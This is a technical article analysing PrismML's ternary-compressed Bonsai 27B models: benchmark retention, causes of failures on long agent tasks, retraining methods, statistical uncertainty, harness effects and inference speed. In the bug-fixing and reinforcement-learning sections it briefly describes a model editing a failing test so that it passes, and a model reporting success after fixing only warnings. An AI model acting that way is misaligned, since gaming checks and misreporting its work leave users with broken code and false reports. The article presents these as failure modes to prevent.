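The model card, PrismML's *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf*, provides figures to test the claim. PrismML ran 15 benchmarks on the July models, their base model Qwen3.6 27B and two conventional conversions of it:

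| Version | True bits per weight | Average score | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 16 | 85.07 | 100% |
| "4-bit" conversion | 5.2 | 84.99 | 99.9% |
| "2-bit" conversion | 2.8 | 72.73 | 85.5% |
| Ternary Bonsai 27B | 1.71 | 80.49 | 94.6% |
| 1-bit Bonsai 27B | 1.125 | 76.11 | 89.5% |

The conventional 2-bit version clearly lost a lot, and Google's Gemma 4 31B showed a similar loss, retaining 87% of its full-precision score at 3.0 bits per weight. But the table has no conventional version between 3.0 and 5.2 bits, so it is unclear whether scores fall suddenly somewhere in that range or decline steadily across it. PrismML also compares its method, which probably includes training, with conversions that people can make in far less time. Its lead is real, but it shows the benefit of the whole process rather than of ternary weights themselves.

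Some evidence from the missing range comes from hipfire, a project for running language models on AMD graphics processors. It measured how far several compressed versions of Qwen3.6 27B diverged from a 4-bit version, using the same kind of divergence as in the distillation example:

| Version | Size | Divergence from 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|
| Plain 3-bit | 11 GB | 0.277 |
| hipfire's own 2-bit | 8.58 GB | 0.612 |
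| Ternary Bonsai 27B | 7.16 GB | 0.536 |
| 1-bit Bonsai 27B | 3.80 GB | 0.629 |

The divergence grows by about 0.28 from four bits to three and by about 0.34 from three to two, so the decline looks steady. However, the test used only about 4,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, and the 4-bit version has zero divergence only because it is the reference.

Bonsai looks worse on the same measurements than on PrismML's benchmarks. The ternary model is only slightly closer to the reference than hipfire's 2-bit version, and the 1-bit model is no closer. The ternary model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was 16.69, compared with 7.42 for the 4-bit version. A model with such an increase in perplexity would not be expected to keep 95% of its benchmark score. One possible explanation is that PrismML trained mainly on mathematics, code and reasoning,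 so the model recovered in those areas but remained weaker on ordinary prose. Hipfire's 2-bit version might also be better than the 2-bit version PrismML tested.

The case for a collapse is strongest in the individual benchmarks. PrismML reports these scores:

| Benchmark | Qwen3.6 27B | "2-bit" conversion | Ternary Bonsai 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (knowledge questions) | 93.4 | 88.9 | 88.1 |
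| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 93.3 | 57.5 | 87.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 87.8 | 56.4 | 82.8 |

The conventional 2-bit version kept 95% of the base model's score on knowledge questions, slightly more than Bonsai, but only 62% on mathematics and 64% on programming. Bonsai kept about 94% on all three. Trying the conventional version on a few factual questions would probably not have revealed these losses.

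A steady rise in small errors can produce this kind of drop. Suppose a solution depends on 1,000 tokens, and a mistake in any of them ruins it. With one mistake per 100,000 tokens, 99% of solutions come out right. With one per 10,000, 90% do, and with one per 1,000, only 37% do. Real models can correct some of their mistakes, so the true curve is less severe, but a tenfold increase in errors can still have little effect at one level of compression and a large one at the next. PrismML's description is therefore fair for long reasoning at just under three bits, but its figures don't show that the problems begin at four bits.

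## Why long tasks failed in September and what was retrained

The September model scored close to Qwen3.8 27B on the tests PrismML published at its release, but it did much worse on jobs with many steps.

### Fixing one bug, step by step

The bug-fixing video in PrismML's November announcement is about a "pytest regression". Pytest runs automatic tests on Python code, and a regression is a fault in something that used to work.

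Suppose a web shop lists 20 products per page, and a function calculates the number of pages by dividing the number of products by 20 and rounding down. For 101 products it returns five pages, so the last product never appears. A test checks that the function returns six.

The harness first puts together a prompt with general instructions, a description of each tool and the request to find and fix the fault. The model writes some reasoning and then a tool call in the exact format that the harness expects, for example:

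```
{"tool": "run", "command": "pytest tests/test_pages.py"}
```

The harness runs the command and appends the output, which includes the line `assert 5 == 6`. The model then generates its next step from all the text so far. Ideally, it opens the file with the function, changes the division to round up, runs the test again and finishes with a short report instead of another tool call.

A compressed model can go wrong at any of these points. If it leaves out a quotation mark, the harness can't parse the call. Some harnesses return an error message and let the model try again, while others stop the run. A call can also have correct syntax but name a file that doesn't exist.

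Misreading a result can do more harm because nothing flags the mistake. In `assert 5 == 6`, the function returned 5 and the test expects 6. A model that confuses the two may change the test to expect 5, so the test passes even though the shop still hides its last product.

In a longer job, the model can lose track of the goal. For example, pytest prints warnings as well as failures, and a model may fix the warnings but not the failures, then report success. By then, the original request may be tens of thousands of tokens back.

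Language models can get stuck repeating themselves because they tend to continue patterns in their text. Once the same failed edit appears twice, a third attempt becomes more likely, so a small shift in the probabilities can start a self-sustaining loop.

The model can also keep thinking until it reaches the token limit. In thinking mode, it has to generate a marker that ends its reasoning before it can call a tool, and a modest drop in the chance of generating that marker can occasionally make it think for far too long. As a made-up example, suppose the base model has a 20% chance of generating the marker after each paragraph. It then thinks for five paragraphs on average and almost never for more than 60. If compression cut the chance to 5%, the average would rise to 20 paragraphs, and nearly 5% of steps would run past 60. With a token limit at that length, the harness would cut those steps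 off before the model called a tool.

PrismML has acknowledged these last two faults in the September model, and Cornelißen reports that the loops occurred in long agent runs.

The pytest video shows that version 2.5 can complete a job like this, but not how often. The September model could already fix three in five bugs in SWE-bench Verified, so PrismML could have filmed a success with that model too. The task in the second video, rebuilding a web page from a screenshot, also requires image input, and there may be no single test the model can run to check that the page is right.

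### What the 98.2% figure measured

In September, PrismML reported that its model retained 98.2% of the base model's performance and called it practically "lossless". The figure compares average scores of 83.9 and 85.4 over 20 benchmarks:

| Category | Benchmarks | September model | Qwen3.8 27B | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic and tool calling | 2 | 77.57 | 79.74 | 97.3% |
| Coding | 4 | 81.58 | 82.17 | 99.3% |
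| Instruction following | 2 | 82.66 | 81.25 | 101.7% |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 3 | 83.95 | 86.66 | 96.9% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 96.57 | 97.06 | 99.5% |
| Vision | 5 | 78.59 | 81.64 | 96.3% |

Each benchmark counts equally, so tool calling makes up only a tenth of the average. If both tool-calling scores had been 20 points lower, the average would have been two points lower.

That category has two tests. BFCLv3 mainly checks whether a model calls the right function with the right inputs, and τ²-bench has the model act as a customer-service agent with tools. Tool calling was a weak point in July, when PrismML's ternary model scored 74.0 and its 1-bit model 66.0, compared with 80.0 for their base model. By September the gap had shrunk to about two points, so the problem looked almost solved.

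In its September announcement, PrismML said that coding agents and long tasks were especially sensitive to damage, and that the model preserved much of the original performance "in exactly these areas". But none of the 20 benchmarks tests whether a model can fix a bug in a whole code repository.

PrismML published the September model's results on such tests in November, alongside those for the new model. On SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 bugs, the September model scored 60.8 and the base model 80.6, so the September model fixed about 100 fewer bugs. On DeepSWE, another software-engineering test, the base model scored 30.1 and the September model 0.

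The September model could still write code. It retained 99% of the base model's score on the four coding benchmarks, which involve writing self-contained pieces of code. The damage more likely affected other skills that long tasks require, such as finding the right file, using error messages and stopping at the right point.

The September model did well on competition mathematics, which also takes long chains of reasoning, so length alone doesn't explain why it failed at long agent tasks. Much of the text in an agent task comes from tools, and the model has to respond to it, whereas in a mathematics problem the model writes almost everything after the question. If PrismML's earlier training concentrated on mathematics, code and reasoning, the model would have had little chance to recover the skill of responding to tool results.

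In July, PrismML criticised conventional low-bit models for hidden damage that, according to PyTorchKR's summary, appears only after people start using the model. The September model had a milder version of the same problem, which PrismML's own average did not show.

### How errors compound, and how repairs help

The cost of small errors depends on how often the model repairs them. Let e be the chance of an error at each step, r the share of errors that the model notices and repairs, and n the number of steps. If any unrepaired error ruins the task, then:

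chance of success = (1 − e × (1 − r))ⁿ

With an error in 1% of steps, this gives:

| Errors repaired | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 37% | 5% |
| Half | 90% | 61% | 22% |
| Nine in ten | 98% | 90% | 74% |

A short test therefore shows little about how well a model repairs its errors. Over 20 steps, a model that repairs no errors does only 16 points worse than one that repairs nine in ten, but over 100 steps it does 53 points worse.

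Repairing nine in ten errors helps exactly as much as making a tenth as many. A compressed model may need more accurate weights to make fewer errors, and those take up more space. Repairing errors is a behaviour that a developer can train without making the file larger.

The formula assumes that every step matters and carries the same risk, and that errors are independent. Real tasks break all three assumptions. An agent can open the wrong file and lose only time. Some tasks depend on one hard decision, so the number of steps hardly matters. Errors also cluster. If half the tasks had no errors and the other half had errors in 2% of steps, the average would still be 1%, but 57% of the 100-step tasks would succeed without repairs, instead of 37%.

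PrismML's own scores also suggest that a steady error rate doesn't fully explain the failures. If a compressed model faced the same added risk at every step, the share of the base model's score it retained would shrink by a constant factor with each step. The September model retained 75% on SWE-bench Verified. For it to retain only 5% on DeepSWE, which would still have meant a score of 1.5, the DeepSWE tasks would have to be more than ten times as long as those in SWE-bench Verified. Version 2.5 retained 94% on SWE-bench Verified and 90% on DeepSWE, which would require the same tasks to be only 1.7 times as long.

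The DeepSWE tasks presumably stayed the same, so something else probably made the September model fail. It may have started looping once the text reached a certain length. It may also have had trouble with the call format in mini-swe-agent, the simple harness PrismML lists for this test. In that case, a narrow fix could explain much of the improvement from 0 to 27.

### What PrismML changed

PrismML's aims for version 2.5, which include reading tool output correctly and avoiding loops, cover most of the failures in the pytest example. They don't include reducing malformed calls, which makes sense because the September model already scored close to the base model on the tool-calling benchmarks.

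PrismML says the new model finishes tasks in fewer turns and with fewer tokens, as expected if it loops less and recovers sooner. A model can also use fewer turns by giving up early, but the higher scores make that unlikely here.

Cornelißen, citing the model card, reports that version 2.5 reaches 90% of the base model's level in agentic coding, up from 63% in September. These percentages match the combined scores on SWE-bench Verified, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work in a command-line terminal. But the score on LiveCodeBench, which tests the writing of individual programs, fell from 83.8 to 83.0. So PrismML seems to have improved how the model works through a task much more than its ability to write code.

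Since the file is no larger than before, most of the September loss on long tasks must have been avoidable at 1.76 bits per weight. Three values per weight were enough for much better agent behaviour, but the September model had not learned it.

The announcement does not describe the training that achieved this. But PrismML offers to train Bonsai models further on data from a customer's field, so it evidently has a working process for teaching them new behaviour.

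### Ways to teach an agent to recover

The simplest method is to train the compressed model on recorded runs in which a strong model completed a task. The compressed model learns to reproduce the strong model's reasoning and tool calls. The tool output stays in the text, but the model is not trained to predict it.

Such recordings contain few of the mistakes that a compressed model makes. In the web-shop example, the strong model rounds up straight away. The compressed model might keep rounding down and add 1 to every result. That correctly gives six pages for 101 products, but it also gives six for 100 products, which need only five, so a second test fails. None of the recordings shows what to do next. The developer can add runs in which the strong model makes a mistake and corrects it, but has to guess which mistakes will matter.

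Distillation on the model's own runs removes the guesswork. The compressed model attempts the task, and the base model then calculates its own probabilities at every point of that attempt. Suppose an edit has just failed. The compressed model gives a 70% chance to repeating it and 30% to trying something else, while the base model gives 10% and 90%. Because the text now comes from the compressed model, developers often reverse the divergence formula, with q for the compressed model's probabilities and p for the base model's:

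D = Σ q · ln(q/p) = 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.1) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.9) ≈ 1.03

Training reduces this number by moving the compressed model's probabilities towards the base model's. The correction applies at the point where the run went wrong, even if the attempt failed. But a model that learns to match its teacher will rarely do much better than the teacher.

Six of the seven scores in PrismML's November table are below the base model's, and the seventh is only 1.1 points above. Distillation could explain these results, but so could any other method that repaired most of the damage.

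Reinforcement learning needs only a way to check the result, not a teacher. Suppose the model attempts a task eight times and two attempts pass the tests. A common method gives each success 1 and each failure 0, then subtracts the average, 0.25, so successful attempts score +0.75 and failed ones −0.25. Training then makes the model's choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. An attempt that loops until the token limit counts as a failure, so the method discourages loops without anyone having to define them.

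When all eight attempts fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, this happens in 92% of groups. The September model solved nothing on DeepSWE, so it would have learned very little from tasks that hard, and PrismML would have had to start with easier ones. The developer also has to block false successes, such as an agent changing the test to expect five pages.

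Many of PrismML's intended uses, including document summaries, have no automatic test. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on office work of this kind, with a reward designed for each task. The company started from an open model, GLM-5.3 Flash, and reports an average gain of 4.1 points on six benchmarks with 6.5% fewer tokens. Reinforcement learning could therefore have produced PrismML's combination of better results and fewer tokens, but so could distillation if the base model loops less.

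With all these methods, if the training comes before the conversion to ternary weights, rounding can erase small adjustments. For example, if the sizes of the weights are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05 and training increases each by 0.0002, only about one weight in 250 crosses a fixed rounding threshold and gets a new digit. Training through the rounding step can correct for such losses, so it seems safer for behaviour that compression has already damaged once.

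### DaisyRose-27B, trained from the same base

Six days before Bonsai 2.5 came out, RadixArk released DaisyRose-27B, an agent model built on Qwen3.8 27B, and described its training in detail. RadixArk trained the model by reinforcement learning on long agent tasks (RadixArk, *DaisyRose-27B*, 2026). It used neither supervised training on examples nor distillation (Le Fil IA, *RadixArk lance DaisyRose-27B, un modèle de 27 milliards de paramètres*, 2026). DaisyRose is not ternary and takes up about 52 GB at 16 bits per weight.

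RadixArk and its partner Eigent AI built thousands of candidate tasks and kept about 1,200. They ran the base model on each task, then redesigned the task to bring out mistakes they wanted the model to stop making. They adjusted the difficulty until the base model succeeded neither too often nor too rarely, so that groups of attempts would give the model something to learn from. Each task chains several problems together, so an early mistake affects the later stages. RadixArk reviewed the tasks along with the model's attempts, and fixed or removed any tasks the model could pass without solving them.

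An attempt could last an hour and a half, with more than 100 tool calls and more than 256,000 tokens of output. Some sessions reached a million tokens, and the harness summarised earlier parts to keep them manageable. The run took 18 days on 144 NVIDIA H200 processors. Of these, 128 ran the agent to produce attempts and 16 trained the model. At RadixArk's reported speed of 16,800 tokens per second, the model trained on roughly 26 billion tokens over the 18 days.

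RadixArk leads with a rise from 5.6 to 12.0 on Terminal-Bench 4.1, but that comparison is weak. According to PyTorchKR's *RadixArk, 과제 1,200개 강화학습만으로 Qwen3.8-27B를 다듬은 DaisyRose-27B 공개 (feat. Miles)* (2026), the 5.6 is an outside firm's measurement on version 4.0 of the test. Le Fil IA adds that DaisyRose's scores are the better of two runs at different precisions, which slightly favours DaisyRose in every comparison.

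RadixArk and PrismML both report scores before and after training on two of the same tests:

| Test | Qwen3.8 27B, RadixArk's figure | DaisyRose | September model | Bonsai 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 73.0 | 75.5 | 52.8 | 60.1 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 42.2 | 46.2 | 0 | 27.0 |

Bonsai gained more on both, but that doesn't make PrismML's training better. PrismML was mostly restoring abilities that the base model still had, and it could use that model as a teacher, whereas RadixArk had to push an undamaged model beyond what it could already do.

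PrismML's two releases were almost ten weeks apart, which was long enough for a project like RadixArk's, whose test environments ran for nine weeks. But those environments used 63,000 hours of processor time, and distillation, which gives feedback on every token, would probably have restored the lost behaviour with less computation.

The two companies also report different DeepSWE v1.1 scores for the untouched base model, 42.2 from RadixArk and 30.1 from PrismML. The 12-point difference presumably comes from the test conditions, such as the harness or the limits on time and tokens. Bonsai 2.5's score of 27 is 90% of the base model's score under PrismML's conditions. It is 64% of RadixArk's figure, but that percentage has no clear meaning because the two tests ran differently.

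## What PrismML's benchmarks show

In its November announcement, PrismML gives scores for the base model, the September model and version 2.5 on seven tests. Each score is the percentage of tasks the model got right. The last two columns show retention, the compressed model's score as a percentage of the base model's:

| Test | Qwen3.8 27B | September model | Bonsai 2.5 | Retention, September | Retention, 2.5 |
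|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.6 | 60.8 | 75.6 | 75% | 94% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 30.1 | 0 | 27.0 | 0% | 90% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 70.8 | 52.8 | 60.1 | 75% | 85% |
| AppWorld | 93.2 | 51.2 | 90.5 | 55% | 97% |
| τ³-Bench | 72.8 | 69.1 | 73.9 | 95% | 102% |
| BigCodeBench | 61.5 | 57.2 | 60.3 | 93% | 98% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 87.6 | 83.8 | 83.0 | 96% | 95% |

PrismML ran the tests in thinking mode with the reasoning effort set to "xhigh", according to Local Model Watch's *「Ternary-Bonsai-2.5-27B-GGUF」27Bの3値化テキスト生成モデル* (2026), a Japanese article that reproduces tables from the model card. This setting controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers, so people who lower it to save time on a laptop may get worse results.

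### What the tasks are

The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from real issue reports for 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code from before the developers' fix, and has to write its own fix. Hidden tests then check that the fault is gone and everything else still works. The developers' fixes have been public for years, so Qwen's training text may have included some of them, which would inflate all three scores.

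In DeepSWE, an agent also has to change a real codebase, and automatic tests check the result, but the tasks are longer and harder. The base model solves four in five tasks on SWE-bench Verified but fewer than one in three on DeepSWE.

Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks, each with a time limit. The agent works at a command line inside an isolated copy of a small computer system, where it might have to compile an old program, recover a damaged database or train a small model. A script checks the system when the agent has finished, so any method that produces the right result counts.

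AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, including email, shopping, music and payments, and fills them with the data of about 100 invented people. A typical task is to work out what each flatmate owes for a shared bill and send the payment requests. The agent writes code that operates the apps, and a program then checks that the agent made the required changes and no others. Of the 750 tasks, 168 are in the normal test set and 417 are in a harder one.

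τ³-Bench casts the model as a customer-service agent with a written company policy and tools for looking up and changing records. Another language model plays the customer, who may ask for something the policy forbids, such as a refund on a ticket that doesn't allow one. Scoring depends mainly on whether the records are right at the end of the conversation. The previous version, τ²-bench, had about 280 tasks.

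The last two benchmarks don't require an agent. BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks in which the model writes a Python function that combines existing software libraries, for example to read a file and plot its contents. Version 6 of LiveCodeBench has 1,055 problems from programming competitions. In both benchmarks, a solution counts only if it passes every test. LiveCodeBench records when each problem appeared so that developers can test a model on problems newer than its training text. But the newest problems in version 6 date from spring 2025, more than a year before Qwen released the base model, so its training text may include even these.

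### How the model card arrives at 90%

The 90% retention for agentic coding that Cornelißen reports from the model card, and the 63% for September, come from adding up three of the scores before dividing:

- Base model: 80.6 + 30.1 + 70.8 = 181.5
- September model: 60.8 + 0 + 52.8 = 113.6, which is 63% of 181.5
- Bonsai 2.5: 75.6 + 27.0 + 60.1 = 162.7, which is 90% of 181.5

Another method is to calculate retention for each test first and then average the three percentages. For version 2.5, this makes almost no difference:

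(93.8 + 89.7 + 84.9) / 3 = 89.5%

For the September model, it makes a large one:

(75.4 + 0 + 74.6) / 3 = 50.0%

Adding the scores before calculating retention gives less weight to hard tests. DeepSWE contributes only 30.1 of the base model's 181.5 points, so a model that scores zero on it loses 17 percentage points of retention, compared with 33 if all three tests count equally. Both methods are defensible, but PrismML's makes its improvement look smaller.

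Retention also looks high when the base model is close to a perfect score. On AppWorld, version 2.5 retains 97%, but it has 40% more failures. It fails 9.5% of the tasks, while the base model fails 6.8%. On SWE-bench Verified, it has 26% more failures. Someone who has to clean up after each failed run will care more about the increase in failures than about retention.

### Tool calling and general ability

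The model card's tool-calling score is the average of five tests, including AppWorld and τ³-Bench. Local Model Watch also lists the other three. Version 4 of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) adds tasks such as searching the web and using a memory.

| Test | Qwen3.8 27B | September model | Bonsai 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 80.6 | 80.2 | 82.0 |
| BFCL v3 | 71.2 | 70.3 | 72.6 |
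| BFCL v4 | 70.8 | 64.4 | 67.2 |
| Average of all five | 77.7 | 67.0 | 77.2 |

Version 2.5 averages half a point below the base model, retaining 99% of its score. Most of the improvement since September comes from AppWorld, which accounts for 39 of the 51 points gained in total across the five tests. Without AppWorld, the averages would be 73.9 for the base model, 71.0 for the September model and 73.9 for version 2.5.

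The large effect on AppWorld fits the pattern of failures in September. AppWorld's tasks require many calls in a row, each using the output of the one before, and the September model lost nearly half its score there.

The card's third group consists of 16 general benchmarks. Cornelißen reports that version 2.5 averages 82.1 on them and the base model 84.3, so version 2.5 retains 97.4% of the base model's score. This isn't directly comparable to the 98.2% that PrismML advertised in September, which covered a different set of benchmarks.

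Scores for the same test can also change from one release to the next. In September, PrismML's average for the base model on τ²-bench and BFCL v3 was 79.7. The November scores on those tests average 75.9 for the same base model. PrismML labels its November BFCL v3 scores "native", which may mean that it presented the tools to the models in a different format. Whatever the cause, the September and November scores shouldn't be compared with each other.

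### The gaps that remain

In points, version 2.5 is furthest behind its base model on Terminal-Bench, where it scores 10.7 lower. Comparing the improvement since September with the September model's original loss gives the same picture:

| Test | Points lost in September | Points regained | Share regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 42.0 | 39.3 | 94% |
| DeepSWE | 30.1 | 27.0 | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 19.8 | 14.8 | 75% |
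| BigCodeBench | 4.3 | 3.1 | 72% |
| Terminal-Bench | 18.0 | 7.3 | 41% |

Terminal-Bench performance may be harder to restore because the tasks have so little in common. Fixing different bugs in Python projects takes much the same skills, but the command-line tasks require detailed knowledge of many unrelated programs and their options. If compression removed some of that knowledge, teaching the model to recover from errors wouldn't restore it. The time limits could also lower the score, because the model still thinks for longer than its base model. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

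The slight fall on LiveCodeBench since September, the only one among the seven tests, could easily be chance.

### Which differences could be chance

A benchmark contains only a sample of the tasks people might give a model, and another sample would produce a somewhat different score. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error. For a model that solves a share p of n tasks, it is:

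SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

On SWE-bench Verified, the standard error is √(0.756 × 0.244 / 500), or 1.9 percentage points, for version 2.5 and 1.8 points for the base model. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. The difference of 5.0 points therefore has a standard error of 2.6 points. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of more than two standard errors is unlikely to be due to chance.

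The calculation requires the number of tasks, which can be checked against the scores. Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified is worth 0.2 points, so a single run can only produce a score with an even last digit. All six scores that Local Model Watch lists for this test, including three for other compressed versions of the base model, end in an even digit. If PrismML had averaged two runs, about half the scores should have ended in an odd digit, so it probably ran each model once.

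On Terminal-Bench, five of the six listed scores correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 89. For example, the base model's 70.8 is 63 tasks, and the September model's 52.8 is 47. Version 2.5's score of 60.1 would be 53.5 tasks, so it is probably an average of two runs, or of some other even number. If so, the table would be comparing an average with single runs.

The DeepSWE scores are consistent with two attempts at each of 113 tasks. The smallest number of attempts that can produce all the listed nonzero scores (30.1, 27.0, 22.6 and 17.7) is 226.

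With these task counts, the differences and their standard errors are:

| Test | Tasks | Bonsai 2.5 minus September model | Bonsai 2.5 minus base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | +14.8 ± 2.9 | −5.0 ± 2.6 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | +27.0 ± 4.2 | −3.1 ± 6.0 |
| Terminal-Bench | 89 | +7.3 ± 7.4 | −10.7 ± 7.1 |
| AppWorld | 168 | +39.3 ± 4.5 | −2.7 ± 3.0 |
| τ³-Bench | 300 | +4.8 ± 3.7 | +1.1 ± 3.6 |
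| BigCodeBench | 1,140 | +3.1 ± 2.1 | −1.2 ± 2.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,055 | −0.8 ± 1.6 | −4.6 ± 1.5 |

The errors in the table assume a single run for every score, the smaller AppWorld test set, 300 tasks for τ³-Bench and all of LiveCodeBench v6. Many developers run only the most recent LiveCodeBench problems. If PrismML did the same, the errors in the last row would be larger.

The improvements on SWE-bench Verified, DeepSWE and AppWorld are far too large to be due to chance. The September model solved none of the 113 DeepSWE tasks. If its true success rate had been above about 3%, it would almost certainly have solved at least one.

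The improvement on Terminal-Bench is about the size of its standard error, so that test alone is weak evidence that version 2.5 is better at command-line work. On τ³-Bench, version 2.5 beats its base model by 1.1 points, which is less than a third of the standard error, so the result is no reason to think that compression or retraining made the model better than the original at customer service.

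Version 2.5 trails the base model by more than two standard errors only on LiveCodeBench, though the gap on SWE-bench Verified comes close. Its average on the three agentic coding tests is 6.3 points below the base model's, with a standard error of 3.2, so that gap is about two standard errors. On the same average, it leads the September model by 16.4 points, with a standard error of only 3.0.

These errors are probably too large, because the models attempted the same tasks and one is a compressed copy of the other. Two unrelated models scoring 80.6 and 75.6 should get different results on about 172 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A compressed copy should differ from its original on fewer. Suppose the two differed on only 75 tasks, with the base model alone solving 50 and version 2.5 alone solving 25. The difference would still be 5.0 points, but its error would drop to 1.7, and chance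 would be very unlikely to explain the loss. So the gap on SWE-bench Verified is most likely real, and the one on Terminal-Bench may be as well.

### One base model, two DeepSWE scores

The standard error covers only variation from the choice of tasks, not from the harness, which can matter more. For example, RadixArk reports a DeepSWE score of 42.2 for the base model, while PrismML reports 30.1.

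PyTorchKR traced RadixArk's figure of 42.2 to Qwen's own model card and found that Qwen had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as the harness. PrismML used mini-swe-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line. Claude Code also has dedicated tools for searching and editing files, and it manages the context during long jobs. The 12-point gap may have other causes too, but it is four times the 3.1 points by which version 2.5 trails its base model on this test.

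The mix of harnesses may also understate how much RadixArk's own model, DaisyRose-27B, improves on its base model, Qwen. RadixArk compares DaisyRose's 46.2 with Qwen's 42.2, a four-point improvement. But it ran DaisyRose with mini-swe-agent, and PrismML measured only 30.1 for Qwen with that harness. If the two companies' settings were otherwise alike, DaisyRose's improvement would be about 16 points.

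Harnesses often have a large effect on scores. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) argues that an agentic score reflects both the model and its harness. One research team raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points without changing the model. Marie also found that Anthropic reported 26.9% for Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench, while Meta reported 50.3% for the same model.

Qwen's and PrismML's scores for the base model are much closer together on Terminal-Bench. In August, 凤凰网's *阿里开源Qwen3.8-27B，270亿参数模型编程能力超越Qwen3.7-Plus* (2026) gave Qwen's score as 73.0 for work in a terminal, which PyTorchKR identifies as Terminal-Bench 2.1. PrismML's score of 70.8 is two tasks lower. Measured against Qwen's figure, version 2.5 would retain 82% of the base model's score instead of 85%.

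PrismML evaluated the base model and both compressed models itself, so its retention figures are more trustworthy than a comparison of scores from different companies. But they may not carry over to another harness. If version 2.5 gained the same 12 points on DeepSWE from switching to Claude Code as the base model did, it would score 39.1 and retain 93% of the base model's score. If it gained nothing, it would retain 64%. It might gain less than the base model because a harness with more tools and longer instructions gives a compressed model more chances to make mistakes. Anyone planning to use the model with a particular harness would have to test it there.

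### Compared with the leading models

The strongest models score far higher on DeepSWE. Marie lists launch scores for four released around the start of September. Ornith (2026), a developer of open models, gives scores for two more but does not state the version of DeepSWE. Le Fil IA gives the score for Inkling 2 Small, an open model with 594 billion parameters.

| Model | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
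|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 75.4 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 74.1 | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 73.7 | – |
| Inkling 2 Small | 72.1 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 67.4 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 59.0 | 85.0 |
| Ornith-1.5-397B | 56.0 | 86.1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B (PrismML's test) | 30.1 | 70.8 |
| Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B | 27.0 | 60.1 |

The companies ran these tests under different conditions, so the order within the top group means little. But the best DeepSWE score is 48 points higher than Bonsai's, and a harness effect as large as the one measured for the base model would close only a quarter of that gap. The four launch scores are also three months old, so the current gap is probably wider.

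Compression accounts for only about 3 points of the 48-point gap on DeepSWE. The rest comes from the base model, which is much weaker than the leading models at long software jobs. Compression matters more on Terminal-Bench, where version 2.5 is 26 points behind Ornith's largest model and 10.7 points behind its own base model.

The newer versions of Terminal-Bench are much harder for a model of this size. The base model, Qwen3.8 27B, scored only 5.6 on version 4.0, so even a perfect copy of it would fail about 19 out of 20 tasks. The comparison scores that Marie quotes from Anthropic's September announcement range from 37.3 to 55.8.

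## Memory and speed on real hardware

A computer can generate text only as fast as it can read the model's weights. The storage on the processor chip itself holds only some tens of megabytes, so the weights have to come from memory again on each pass through the model. Bandwidth, the amount of data a processor can read from memory per second, therefore sets a limit:

tokens per second ≤ bandwidth / size of the weights

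NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, has a bandwidth of 1,008 GB/s. For the 5.93 GB of weights in version 2.5, that gives:

1,008 / 5.93 ≈ 170 tokens per second

For the two larger files, the limit falls to 140 (PQ2_0) and 132 (Q2_0). The formula slightly underestimates the limit because it counts the whole token table, while the model looks up only one row per token. Excluding the other rows removes 0.28 GB from the calculation and raises the limit for the smallest file to about 178.

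Real speeds are lower. Bartlett ran the September model and a 4-bit version of the base model on an RTX 3090, which has a bandwidth of 936 GB/s:

| | 4-bit version | September model (PQ2_0) |
|---|---|---|
| File size | 17.9 GB | 7.2 GB |
| Limit from bandwidth, tokens per second | 52 | 130 |
| Measured tokens per second | 42.1 | 77.6 |
| Measured time per token | 23.7 ms | 12.9 ms |
| Time to read the weights at full bandwidth | 19.1 ms | 7.7 ms |
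| Remaining time | 4.6 ms | 5.2 ms |

The 4-bit file is 2.5 times as large, but the September model was only 1.84 times as fast. Bartlett attributes the gap to unpacking the ternary digits. That is probably only part of the reason, because the 4-bit version spends nearly as much time on work other than reading weights, and both models spend time on tasks such as starting each operation. If the card reached only 90% of its rated bandwidth, this remaining time would be 2.5 ms for the 4-bit version and 4.3 ms for the ternary one, and unpacking would matter more.

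This overhead has the largest effect on the fastest hardware. NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre processor, can read 3,350 GB/s, which sets a limit of 565 tokens per second. In July, PrismML measured 98 tokens per second on it with the ternary model and 104.8 with the 1-bit model, even though the 1-bit model had only about half as much data to read. Starting and synchronising the operations took longer than reading the weights.

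### How MTP gets past the limit

PrismML reports 204 tokens per second for version 2.5 on the RTX 4090. This can be 20% above the limit of 170 because the limit applies to passes through the model, and multi-token prediction (MTP) can produce several tokens per pass. Most drafting methods need a second, smaller model, but MTP uses an extra layer built into Qwen's models, as jeanfbrito explains in *Qwen 3.6 27B with Native MTP on llama.cpp*.

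Suppose the agent in the web-shop example is writing `return math.ceil(products / 20)` and has reached `return math`.

1. The small extra layer drafts the next three tokens: `.`, `floor` and `(`.
2. The full model processes all three drafts in one pass. This gives its own scores for the token after `math`, after `math.`, after `math.floor` and after `math.floor(`.
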